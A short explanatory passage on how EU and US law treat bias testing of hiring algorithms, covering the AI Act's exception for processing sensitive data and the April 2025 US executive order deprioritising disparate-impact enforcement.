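European data-protection law generally restricts the processing of sensitive data such as race, health and sexual orientation. The AI Act makes an exception when a developer of a high-risk system strictly needs such data to find and correct bias. The developer must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. It must also restrict access to the data, keep them from other parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The exception doesn't oblige applicants to provide this information, so the records could still have gaps. These duties were originally due to begin for hiring software in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

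US federal policy has moved away from comparing outcomes between groups. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, an employer can be liable for a practice that disproportionately excludes one group, even without intending to discriminate, unless the practice is job-related and necessary. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The order can't repeal the disparate-impact provision that Congress added to employment law in 1991, so rejected applicants can still sue. New York employers must still publish their ratios, but the federal agencies that wrote the four-fifths rule are now less likely to act on a low ratio.
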